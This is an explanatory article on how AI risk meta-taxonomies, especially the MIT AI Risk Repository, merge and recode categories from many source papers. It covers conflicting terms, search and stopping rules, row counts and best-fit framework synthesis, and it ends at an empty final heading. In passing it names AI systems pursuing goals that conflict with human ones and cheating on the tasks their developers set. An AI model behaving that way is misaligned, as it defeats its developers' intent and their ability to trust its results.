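# How meta-taxonomies of AI risk merge categories from many source papers

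## What AI risk taxonomies classify, and why their terms conflict

An AI risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence into named categories, such as discrimination, misinformation or environmental damage. University researchers, AI companies and public bodies have written dozens of them, most since 2020. Safety teams use them to decide what to test for, and people who maintain incident databases use them to classify incidents. A meta-taxonomy collects the categories from many taxonomies and re-sorts them into a single set. Each paper, policy or report that supplies categories is called a source document.

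The source documents do not share a vocabulary, which is both the main reason to build a meta-taxonomy and the main obstacle to doing so. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives "privacy" as an example. In one document, a privacy risk is the chance that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data, while in another, privacy means freedom from government surveillance. A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by removing personal records before training, but that does not protect someone whom the police track across a city with face recognition cameras.

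Psychologists call it the jingle error when people use one name for different things and take them for the same thing. The jangle error is the reverse, in which people use different names for the same thing. When a chatbot makes up a fact, some authors write that it "hallucinates", others that it "confabulates", and others classify the behaviour as "misinformation". Anyone who merges taxonomies by matching category names will commit both errors, putting leaks and surveillance in one category because they share a name and counting made-up facts three times because they have three names. The only way to avoid this is to read the category descriptions, and some source documents give hardly any.

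The AI Risk Repository is the best-known attempt to merge AI risk taxonomies. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain it as a public database and screen newly suggested documents twice a year. The version that Slattery and colleagues describe in their March 2026 paper has 1,725 entries from 74 source documents. Each entry, or extracted risk, is one category or subcategory copied from a source document. The team classifies the entries using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes a risk, whether they cause it intentionally, and when. The Domain Taxonomy has seven subject areas, from discrimination to failures of the AI system itself.

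### One hiring tool, four terms

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications. The developers trained it on the company's past hiring decisions, made when managers favoured men. The standard terms of risk analysis refer to different parts of this example.

| Term | Meaning | In the hiring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | Hiring records that favour men, and nobody checking the scores |
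| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The tool scores women below equally qualified men |
| Harm | Damage to people, society, animals or the environment | A qualified woman gets no interview and loses the salary |
| Risk | The possibility of the harm; many authors add how likely and how bad it is | How often this happens to applicants, and what it costs them |

The source leads to the hazard, which leads to the harm, and the risk is a judgement about the whole chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes much larger dangers the same way, as step-by-step pathways from an initial hazard to the resulting harms.

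Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a similar example in which the hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias that harms or benefits some groups disproportionately. The risk is a pair of ratings. Severity is "critical" because the bias could injure several people or cause consequential errors for many, and likelihood is "occasional", which covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten. An error rate of one qualified woman in fifty wrongly rejected by the hiring tool would also fall in that range.

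Other authors draw the boundaries differently. Khlaaf defines hazards as conditions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an industry and academic consortium's description of a safety test, defines a hazard as a source or situation with a potential for harm. The skewed hiring records could count as a hazard under either definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence for the Paris AI Action Summit, restricts hazards to events and activities, which excludes the records because they are neither. The line between a risk source and a hazard therefore depends on the glossary. The general vocabulary of risk management does not settle it, since it allows a hazard to be one type of risk source.

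"Risk" itself is defined even less consistently. Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis, an association of risk researchers, and define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. They add that the term has many other definitions. One of the most influential is in ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note to the definition explains that the effect can be positive, negative or both.

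The two definitions give different results for the hiring tool. Under the Society for Risk Analysis wording, the possibility that a qualified woman misses out on a job is a risk, whoever runs the tool and whatever they want from it. Under ISO 31000, what counts as a risk depends on whose objectives are at stake. If they are the employer's, a discrimination lawsuit counts, and so does the chance that the tool finds better staff than the managers did. The applicant's loss counts only if fair treatment is one of the employer's objectives or if unfairness gets in the way of another. This is a sensible way for a company to think about its own decisions, but it would be a poor basis for a public catalogue of what AI can do to people, because the same event would be included or excluded depending on whose objectives were used.

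Neither definition requires a number, but several others do, or nearly do. The *International AI Safety Report* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking harms, multiplies the expected impact by the probability that a system errs, malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker. If 2,000 qualified women apply and the tool wrongly rejects one in fifty, the expected harm is forty lost interviews.

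By that standard, hardly anything in the AI Risk Repository is a complete risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity, and they describe the Domain Taxonomy as a catalogue of "hazards and harms". The merger is probably possible only because the definition of risk is loose enough to cover one author's causes, another's hazards and another's harms. The drawback is that all three end up under the name "risk".

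### A taxonomy of harms under the label of hazards

Charlie Pownall and Kanayama (2025) think these mix-ups do real damage. Their opinion piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Risks vs. Harms*, collects examples. A Microsoft taxonomy counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a harm alongside monetary loss. Pownall and Kanayama also complain that the *International AI Safety Report* mischaracterised AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

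The report's chapter on risk identification cites four works as "taxonomies of hazards", but at least one of them classifies harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the AIAAIC taxonomy, which was built from more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. Its nine top-level categories are kinds of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The chapter defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so the label is wrong by the report's own definition. The report's examples of what such taxonomies list, including memorisation of training data and malicious usage, match none of the nine categories. The paper also states explicitly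 that it classifies harms "as distinguished from causes or risks".

The slip is small, since the sentence only offers evaluators a possible starting point and uses one label for four citations. Pownall also has a stake in the complaint as a co-author of the taxonomy. AIAAIC's own usage is also inconsistent. Its working group set out to build a taxonomy of "near-term risks and harms", and its annotators may mark a harm as "potential" when reports about an incident suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. Many other authors would call that a risk, and Pownall and Kanayama's own rule would exclude it because they reserve "harm" for damage that has already occurred. They describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which drops the uncertainty that every other definition here keeps in some form. They also suggest that companies prefer to talk of risks because the word makes present damage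 sound speculative, but they offer no evidence for this.

The mistake would cause more problems for someone merging taxonomies than for a reader of the report. If they sorted by the report's label, they would put reputational damage and writing malware in the same class, although writing malware is one way to cause reputational damage.

### Five ways in which two taxonomies can fail to fit

A shared glossary would help, but two taxonomies can use every word in the same sense and still be incompatible.

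They may classify different things. Slattery and colleagues found that some source documents sort risks by cause and others by effect, and that neither kind of category would hold the other's entries. Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy sorts by when an AI system became dangerous and whether somebody meant it to, while Abercrombie and colleagues sort by the kind of damage people suffered. The hiring tool goes under "by mistake, before deployment" in the first and under human rights or financial harm in the second. The categories of one can't be mapped onto those of the other, because mistakes can lead to every kind of damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split among incident taxonomies, where one family explains why something happened and another records what harm it did. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a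 scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that instead sorts by the layer in which harm originates: the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, or the wider society.

Causes and effects are hard to separate, even in taxonomies designed to do so. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that the repository's Domain Taxonomy, which is meant to classify effects, includes "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which can equally be a cause. The 2026 version still includes this category. The paper proposes separate taxonomies for harms and risk sources. Ontologies extend this separation by recording causes, events and consequences as distinct but linked terms in a formal vocabulary.

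Taxonomies also differ in level of detail, which distorts counts. The *International AI Safety Report* contrasts a broad risk, that a model makes up misinformation, with a specific one, that it invents a polling place when a voter asks where to go. The repository has entries as broad as "Privacy risks" and as narrow as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", and each counts as one. A topic may therefore have many entries because many authors worried about it, or because a few authors split it finely. The narrow entry can always be folded into the broad one, but splitting the broad one requires guessing which specific risks it was meant to cover.

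Taxonomies also cover different types of AI. Of the repository's 74 source documents, 27 never define the type they cover. Thirteen concern large language models, ten generative AI, and four artificial general intelligence, meaning systems as broadly capable as people. *Not My Voice!* (2024) covers only speech generators, while Abercrombie and colleagues cover algorithms and automation generally. A hiring tool that adds up points for keywords, without machine learning, fits their taxonomy but perhaps few others. A category called "unreliable output" therefore means something different for a chatbot, a cloned voice and a points system.

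Definitions of harm also differ on who or what can be harmed. *Not My Voice!* defines harm as value loss or damage "to people". *AI Harmonics* adds organisations, society and the environment, so its definition would count a river depleted by a data centre's cooling as harmed even if no people lost by it. About 3% of the repository's source documents consider the welfare of AI systems themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues note that traditional taxonomies concentrate on harm to an organisation or a nation. In the hiring case, that approach would record the employer's lawsuit but miss the harm to applicants. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) addresses this by recording which stakeholders each harm affects, which a category name alone does not show.

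Responsibility is the last of the five. One could blame the biased ranking on the model, the developers who chose the records, the managers who made the old decisions, or the employer who relied on the scores alone. The repository's Causal Taxonomy has three categories, "human", "AI" and "other", and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies cases in which people and systems produce a risk together. *Not My Voice!* distinguishes the party responsible for a harm from the party that suffers it. Critch and Russell organise their taxonomy around accountability. When two source documents attribute the same damage to different parties, recording it as one risk omits the disagreement, while recording it as two inflates the count.

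### What a good taxonomy needs, and why anyone would merge them

The usual standard for taxonomies comes from information systems research, where Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann published a method for developing them in 2013. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, with every object having exactly one characteristic on each dimension. The categories must therefore be mutually exclusive, so that nothing fits two of them, and collectively exhaustive, so that everything fits one. Overlaps make totals add up to more than the number of cases, and gaps leave some cases uncounted. A useful taxonomy should also be concise, robust, comprehensive, explanatory and open to extension.

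AI risk taxonomies mostly fall short of this standard, sometimes by choice. The MLCommons group tried to make its hazard categories mutually exclusive and expected to revise them often. Abercrombie and colleagues chose not to make theirs exclusive because one incident can cause several kinds of harm, and their annotators list as many as they find. Slattery and colleagues observed that many of their source documents cover a lot of ground with overlapping categories, while others are brief and leave things out. Few taxonomies describe a procedure for revision.

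The criteria can also conflict with each other. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. They also point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but that each update breaks comparison with earlier years. A United Nations advisory body on AI called compiling a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Abercrombie and colleagues quote the remark but argue that the attempt is still worth making.

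One could conclude that nobody should merge AI risk taxonomies, and Sidhu and colleagues come close to this view for incident taxonomies. They argue that conflicting definitions of an "incident" cause real problems because legal duties depend on them, whereas several taxonomies can coexist in one database and help answer different questions.

The best argument for merging taxonomies is coverage. Slattery and colleagues found that the average source document touched on 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, the finer divisions of its seven subject areas, with a range from 1 to 20. A safety team that used one published taxonomy as its checklist would probably miss a good deal. The gap is wide, even though the comparison somewhat favors merging because Slattery and colleagues settled on the 24 subdomains after reading those same documents, and a taxonomy of speech generators would not be expected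 to cover them all.

A merged taxonomy also helps readers interpret terms. Someone who finds "privacy" in a company policy, for example, can look up what other authors have meant by it and ask which meaning applies. The Trade and Technology Council of the United States and the European Union called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" to making their approaches to AI risk work together. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) gives some reason to think a shared taxonomy is feasible. Its survey finds that taxonomies vary with their authors' priorities, the systems they cover and the jurisdiction, but roughly agree on the types of risk. The paper also argues that a general taxonomy must be refined for each place where it is used.

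Khlaaf is more critical of such collections. Khlaaf writes that attempts to list every possible hazard and harm do not explain how those harms apply to a particular system, how likely they are, or how to find them. An employer who looked up "unfair discrimination" in the repository would learn that many authors worry about it, but would still have to test the hiring tool for it.

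## How source documents become rows in a risk database

Slattery and colleagues started the AI Risk Repository with a keyword search. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for records whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for artificial intelligence, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Including experts' suggestions, the team had 17,288 unique records. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

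A keyword search, like merging taxonomies by category name, depends on wording, so it can miss a paper that describes the same dangers as "ethical issues" or "social impacts" of AI. The team therefore also checked the reference lists of the documents they had found, looked up later papers that cited them, and asked their authors and other experts what was missing. Of the 43 documents, 21 came from the search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts. The 13 included Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which became the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy.

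### The stopping rule and the missing paper

Two of the researchers used ASReview, an open-source program that ranks unread records by likely relevance. They first labelled 264 randomly chosen records as relevant or irrelevant. The program used those labels to rank the remaining records, showed the most promising one first, and updated the ranking as the researchers labelled more. If the ranking is good, nearly all the relevant papers come up early, and the researchers can stop without reading every abstract.

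The hard part is knowing when to stop. The team followed a published procedure by Boetje and van de Schoot, under which screening ends only when four conditions hold:

- All the key papers, which the screeners know in advance to be relevant, have turned up.
- The screeners have read at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant.
- They have read more than 10% of all records.
- The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

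The aim is to find 95% of the relevant papers. With the first model, which worked from word frequencies, screening met the last three stopping conditions but failed the first, because only three of the four key papers had appeared. The fourth was several thousand places further down the queue, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. They switched to a neural network that compares texts by meaning, trained it on the labels they already had, and found the missing paper within the first two records. They kept reading until another 50 records in a row contained nothing relevant, then checked the records they had rejected for mistakes, using the same stopping rule.

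The switch was the right response, but the other three conditions guarantee little, since all of them were met while a paper the team knew to be relevant was still unread. A run of 50 irrelevant records is also short. If one in every hundred remaining records were relevant, someone reading them in random order would see 50 irrelevant ones in a row about 60% of the time, and the 9,343 unscreened records would include about 93 relevant papers. The real number is probably much lower because the program puts the most likely candidates first, but that depends on how well it ranks them, and the key papers were the only direct test of the ranking. A relevant paper that both models ranked low and that nobody on the team already knew would have been missed.

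### What the exclusion rules keep out

The team wanted broad classifications that propose their own categories, so their rules exclude much work that would ordinarily count as being about AI risk.

| Excluded | What this keeps out |
| --- | --- |
| Documents not in English | A ministry's or regulator's taxonomy with no English version |
| A single sector or location | A taxonomy of what goes wrong with hiring tools, or with AI in one country's hospitals |
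| A single type of risk (added later) | A detailed breakdown of unfair decision-making |
| A single AI tool | A study of the image generator DALL-E |
| Sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, and risk-assessment processes (added later) | A general theory of where risk in AI systems comes from, or a guide to how organisations should assess it |
| Discussion of other people's taxonomies | A commentary that compares existing schemes and proposes none |
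| Consequences without specific risks | An essay on how AI will change society |
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | A doctoral thesis with an original taxonomy |

The language rule exists to avoid translation costs, and it does not exclude whole countries, since 11 of the 74 documents now in the repository have a corresponding author in China. The rules on sectors and single risks probably matter more, because specialists tend to write the most detailed taxonomies. The employer with the biased hiring tool would find "unfair discrimination" in the repository but not a specialist's account of how recruitment software discriminates.

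Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in April 2024 and later added two rules, both of which narrowed the collection. Registration is meant to stop reviewers from fitting the rules to what they find, so the additions are a weakness, though the team disclosed them and explained that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. The single-risk papers they removed would have covered very few subdomains, so the typical coverage of 8 out of 24 comes from taxonomies chosen partly for their breadth.

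The boundaries are also hard to apply. The repository includes *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, which was one of the four key papers, so a list of risk sources is evidently acceptable if it is specific enough. It also includes a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, though all the report's entries fall in one subdomain. The entries from a 2023 paper by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker on harm to animals also fall in one subdomain, partly because of the repository's categories. Their framework distinguishes deliberate cruelty, accidental injury and benefits that animals miss out on, but the repository records all of it under environmental harm.

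### Growth by recommendation

Three updates added the other 31 documents, all of which Slattery and colleagues list as expert recommendations. Anyone can suggest a document through a public form. According to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the inclusion criteria, and the team logs the decision in a public spreadsheet. One author then extracts and classifies the risks and takes unclear cases to the core team.

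| Release | Source documents | Rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| April 2025 | 65 | Over 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) also estimates that the three updates added about 300, 600 and 200 rows. With the original 777, these come to almost 1,900, so the totals are a better guide than these estimates.

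Recommendations now account for 40 of the 74 documents in the collection, and the database search for 21. Recommendations help find government and industry reports, which academic indexes often omit, but they also favour work already known to people in contact with the project. For example, Peter Slattery and Risto Uuk co-wrote both the repository paper and a taxonomy of systemic risks added in April 2025. Another document added that month, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, discusses the repository itself.

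The additions also give a rough check on the original search. At least seven of the 31 added documents date from 2023 or earlier, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. These already existed when the team ran the search, so either the query missed them, they were among the results nobody read, or the team rejected them and later changed its mind. A second search would help show how many similar documents are still missing.

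### From a document to rows

For the first release, five researchers entered the risks from each included document into a spreadsheet, recording the name and description of every risk category and subcategory, along with the page number. They kept the authors' wording and tried not to interpret it. They took this principle from grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive concepts from their material instead of imposing them on it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public home page, describes each risk as linked to its source, with quotes and page numbers.

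This makes the database easy to check, since a user who doubts a row can open the document at the right page. It also makes each row as vague or as precise as the original.

Categories and subcategories both become rows, so one idea can produce several rows. For example, the 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues has a broad area called "Misinformation Harms". This area has two subcategories, "Disseminating false or misleading information" and "Causing material harm by disseminating false or poor information", with medicine and law as examples of the second. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug and the user falls ill, the event belongs under all three headings. The first subcategory describes the hazard, the second describes the resulting harm, and the area covers both, but each becomes a separate row. The whole taxonomy, with its six areas and 20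 subcategories, would produce 26 rows.

### Why rows are not votes

Besides depending on how finely authors divide a topic, row counts are a poor measure of expert concern because the rows are not independent.

Some documents in the repository overlap heavily. Of three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, the 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains, and the 2023 paper covers those and two more. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the international report on AI safety each cover 11 subdomains and have ten in common. Two papers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues overlap less. Each covers six subdomains and they have three in common, so a shared author suggests possible repetition but doesn't prove it.

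Repetition across related papers can change how often a risk appears in a database. In an invented database of 200 rows, three related papers supply 26 rows each. Three of each paper's rows are about false information, and none are about AI systems pursuing their own goals. The other 122 rows include four on false information and 12 on AI systems pursuing their own goals. Removing two of the three related papers leaves 148 rows and reduces the number on false information from 13 to seven, while the number on AI systems pursuing their own goals stays at 12.

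| Category | All 200 rows | One related paper kept (148 rows) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False information | 13 rows, 6.5% | 7 rows, 4.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 12 rows, 6.0% | 12 rows, 8.1% |

The order of the two categories reverses, although no author has changed their views. The second category now makes up a larger share of the rows, even though no rows were added to it.

The Weidinger papers would have a much smaller effect on row shares in the real repository, where two papers with 26 rows each would make up only 3% of the total. The effect is larger for small categories. Twelve documents in the repository mention unequal performance across groups, such as a speech system that works badly for some accents, and three of them are Weidinger papers. If only one of the three counted, the share of documents mentioning it would fall from 16% to 14%.

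Reviews are a less visible source of repetition. At least 27 of the 74 documents are narrative or systematic reviews. When a review repeats a concern from a paper that is also in the repository, both documents produce rows for that concern, even if the review adds nothing to it.

The largest distortion probably comes from differences in how finely documents divide risks. The nine documents added in April 2025 brought in about 600 rows, an average of 67 each, while the original 43 averaged 18. Those nine are an eighth of all the documents but supply about a third of the rows. Multi-agent risks account for 3% of rows and appear in 7% of documents. Competitive dynamics, which covers companies or countries cutting corners in a race to build AI, accounts for only 1% of rows but appears in 21% of documents. Multi-agent risks have more rows because the few documents that discuss them divide them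 much more finely.

Slattery and colleagues report both percentages, and the share of documents is the better guide to how widely authors discuss a topic because it counts each document once per category, however many rows the document has. Related papers and reviews still inflate it. Keeping the duplicates is reasonable, since someone who uses the repository as a catalogue may want every wording of a risk, and the 2023 Weidinger paper adds subdomains that the earlier two lack. But because repetition can inflate both percentages, it makes sense to check the source documents before writing that experts are more concerned about one risk than another.

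### Rows that nobody could classify

Slattery and colleagues classified 1,480 of the 1,725 rows by cause (86%) and 1,506 by domain (87%). Of the 245 rows without a causal code, they report that 136 lacked enough information and 87 did not fit their definition of a risk. The other 22 may be among the entries they describe as too broad to code. In the first release, lack of information and not fitting the definition explained all but one of the uncoded rows.

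The 74 documents include two that contained nothing the team could classify under either taxonomy. One is an article on responsibility for AI. The other, *Summary Report for Binary Classification Model of Credit Risk*, appears from its title to be about a single credit-scoring model, and it is unclear how it passed the rules on sectors and tools.

Some rows in the database are not risks because the researchers copy a document's headings before judging them. For example, an ethics framework may list "fairness" among its concerns, but fairness is a goal, not a risk. The line between risks and goals is not sharp, since the researchers gave a causal code to "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which is also a property that developers want.

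Some causal codes give little information. Each of the three causal factors has an "other" option for unclear cases, and about 8% of risks are coded "other" for all three, up from 4% in the first release. These rows count as classified, but their codes do not show what causes the risk, whether it is intentional or when it occurs.

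## How a starting taxonomy is revised until the risks fit

After copying the risks out of the first 43 documents, Slattery and colleagues had 777 rows and 43 competing ways of sorting them. They could have read every row and built categories from nothing, which is slow, or adopted one published taxonomy unchanged and left out whatever it had no place for. They chose a method between the two, called best-fit framework synthesis, which works as a loop:

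1. Choose an existing framework that comes close to the subject.
2. Write a definition for each of its categories and code the material against them.
3. Collect everything that fits none of the categories.
4. Look for common themes in these leftovers, and add, widen, split or rename categories to make room for them.
5. Code again with the revised version, and repeat until all the relevant material has a place.

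The team ran this procedure separately for the Domain Taxonomy and the Causal Taxonomy.

### A shortcut from health research

Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011) described the method in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*. They had little time to review what adults think about taking aspirin, vitamins and similar products to prevent bowel cancer. They found no model of exactly that subject, but one described how women decide whether to take vitamins and minerals. They took 14 themes from it and coded 20 studies against them. Most of the evidence fitted the themes, but hardly any of it concerned cost or access, perhaps because the model came from a low-income South American country and most of the studies came from richer ones. The reviewers added factors that the model lacked, such as age and gender. They also made the model's decision process less linear, because people who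 had side effects sometimes reconsidered whether to take the product.

At first the two coders kept putting the same evidence under different themes. They agreed more after they wrote a definition for each theme, which is why the second step of the loop includes defining the themes as well as copying their names.

Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) refined the method in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, a review of employees' views on workplace stop-smoking programmes. This time they found five relevant papers with models, and no evidence for preferring any one of them. They merged the models from all five before coding, since a single model would have given a narrower framework. Two reviewers then coded all 15 studies independently. The review added six themes about employers' duties and programme design, which general theories of health behaviour mostly don't cover.

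The 2013 paper also sets out checks on the finished framework. Reviewers should explain why any original theme has disappeared and why they needed each new one. They should also look for evidence that contradicts the framework and test whether it changes when they leave out poorly reported studies. In the smoking review, leaving out the three weakest studies would not have removed any themes.

The AI Risk Repository team used the method somewhat differently from Carroll and colleagues, who found their starting models in a separate search from the one that produced the studies they coded. Slattery and colleagues picked their starting frameworks from the same 43 documents whose risks they were coding, so some of those risks were bound to fit. They also started each taxonomy from a single framework and gave its citation count as one reason for choosing it. A much-cited taxonomy will be familiar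 to readers but may not fit the material. Merging all 43 at the outset would have meant doing most of the synthesis first, though combining two or three might have been manageable. *Patients' experiences and perceived outcomes of manual therapy*, a later health review, starts from two frameworks and leaves room for new themes so that the frameworks "organize rather than constrain" the results.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main drawback is that the starting framework acts as a "lens" and may separate the result from what the original authors had in mind. To guard against this, they kept to the original authors' exact wording when coding the risks, as they had when copying them out. This protects individual rows, since a coder who follows the rule will not read government surveillance into an entry that mentions only data leaks, but it doesn't change which categories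 the coder can choose from.

Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, warns that reviewers who have put a lot of work into a starting model may unconsciously want that work not to go to waste, and so neglect evidence that fundamentally challenges the model. Even a team with no such attachment would have some difficulty noticing a poor set of categories, because coders revise categories in response to material that does not fit. If a category can hold everything they put in it, nothing prompts them to ask whether a different division would have been better.

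### Why one taxonomy became two

Slattery and colleagues could not fit categories based on causes and categories based on effects into one taxonomy. One of their examples is "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", which matches no narrower category such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". A mistake could lead to a privacy leak, a biased ranking or a power cut, so placing it under any one of these effects would be arbitrary.

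The team therefore created separate taxonomies for causes and effects, and every entry can have a code in both. For example, an entry saying that a hiring tool may unintentionally disadvantage women would go under unfair discrimination in the Domain Taxonomy. Its causal codes would probably be "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment".

Using both lets readers separate cases that share a subject. Of the rows on unfair discrimination, 78% present it as unintentional and 2% as intentional. An employer could filter for the 2% to find risks in which somebody designs a system to exclude people. Those risks call for different precautions from a tool that has picked up bias from old records.

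### From language models to AI in general

The Domain Taxonomy started from the 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. The 2022 taxonomy and two related papers were among the most cited in the collection. Its categories were also among the most comprehensive, and its creators had refined it over several publications. It covers six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Weidinger and colleagues labeled half of its 20 subcategories as observed risks and half as anticipated ones, but the repository's taxonomy does not keep these labels.

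The team turned the paper's descriptions into coding rules. For example, the misinformation area covers false or poor-quality output when the user has no malicious intent, while deliberate falsehoods belong under malicious uses. A lawyer unknowingly citing a court case that a chatbot invented would count as misinformation, while a propagandist ordering a thousand fake news stories would count as malicious use.

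In the first round, one author coded 100 rows and discussed the results with a colleague. The most common risks that did not fit the starting taxonomy concerned the AI system itself, which could fail, behave unsafely or have vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. The team added a seventh category for capability and safety, and put attacks on AI systems in the existing information category, which they renamed "Information & Security". They also created subcategories for competitive races and governance failure, and widened existing categories. "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" became a subcategory for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and "Hate speech and offensive language" became "Offensive content". The revised version had 24 subcategories.

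In the second round, the same author coded another 100 rows, rechecked the first 100 and consulted three colleagues. Many rows concerned machine learning generally, or artificial general intelligence, so the team rewrote labels and criteria to cover decisions and actions, such as a hiring tool's ranking of applicants, as well as generated text. The team also merged stereotypes and unfair discrimination with misrepresentation and exclusion. According to the published log, this round also added AI welfare and rights, on the grounds that "safety" could include protecting AI systems from people. But the log's table of the previous version already has a subcategory called "AI sentience and rights", so the log is not an exact record of when each change happened.

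The third round covered the remaining 577 rows. By the end, dangerous capabilities had a separate subdomain from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The two can occur independently. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has no aims of its own, and a system can cheat on the task its developers set without being able to cause mass harm. Lethal autonomous weapons had briefly been a subcategory of the new safety category but ended up as an example under weapons and mass harm in the misuse domain.

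Coding the whole set was worthwhile because small samples can miss rare themes. If eight of the 777 rows shared a theme, a random sample of 100 would miss all eight about a third of the time, and a random sample of 200 would miss them about 9% of the time. When a theme is found late, however, the main categories have already settled, and it is easier to fit the theme into one of them than to redraw the boundaries.

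The first release had 23 subdomains. The 24th, multi-agent risks, appears in the March 2026 paper, but the log ends after the third round and contains no explanation for the addition. All five documents with entries in this subdomain were added to the collection in 2025, so the most likely explanation is that new material created a need for it.

The late addition of the multi-agent category makes earlier documents harder to compare with later ones. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) emphasises risks from "unanticipated interactions of many AI systems". One of its examples is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from different companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The paper was in the repository's first release, but it is listed under weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack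 of robustness, not under multi-agent risks. The team may not have recoded its older rows, or the rule about exact wording may have kept the paper out because its relevant category is called "Diffusion of responsibility". Either way, someone who counted multi-agent risks by year of publication could wrongly conclude that papers in the first release had overlooked them.

The table shows the 24 subdomains, divided by whether the 2022 Weidinger paper has any entries in them.

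| Domain | Subdomains with entries from the Weidinger paper | Subdomains without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | None |
| 2. Privacy & security | Compromise of privacy | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
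| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | None |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and declining job quality; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Competitive dynamics; governance failure |
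| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | None | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

Eleven of the 24 subdomains have no entries from the starting paper, and the ten of these that existed in the first release held about 41% of the risks classified by domain. The original categories would probably have missed an even larger share, because the team also widened many of the other 13 subdomains. This is good evidence that this revision process finds missing subjects. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2011 that a starting model loses its practical advantage if it fits little of the evidence, but this one still fitted more than half.

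The upper level changed much less. Six of the seven domains are the six Weidinger areas, renamed but in their original order. The seventh holds 26% of the risks in the current version, and its contents have little in common. It includes an unreliable medical system, a model that nobody can interpret and an AI system that people mistreat, mainly because none of the Weidinger areas covered them. A team that had started with a good theory of system failure might have split the seventh domain into three.

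The starting framework also brought a causal distinction into the taxonomy meant to describe effects. The Weidinger paper separates misinformation from malicious use by intent, so the Domain Taxonomy largely does too. The repository codes 9% of rows under "False or misleading information" as intentional, compared with 89% under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Much of this difference comes from the definitions used to assign rows to categories, rather than from how the literature describes the two kinds of risk.

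### From eight pathways to three factors

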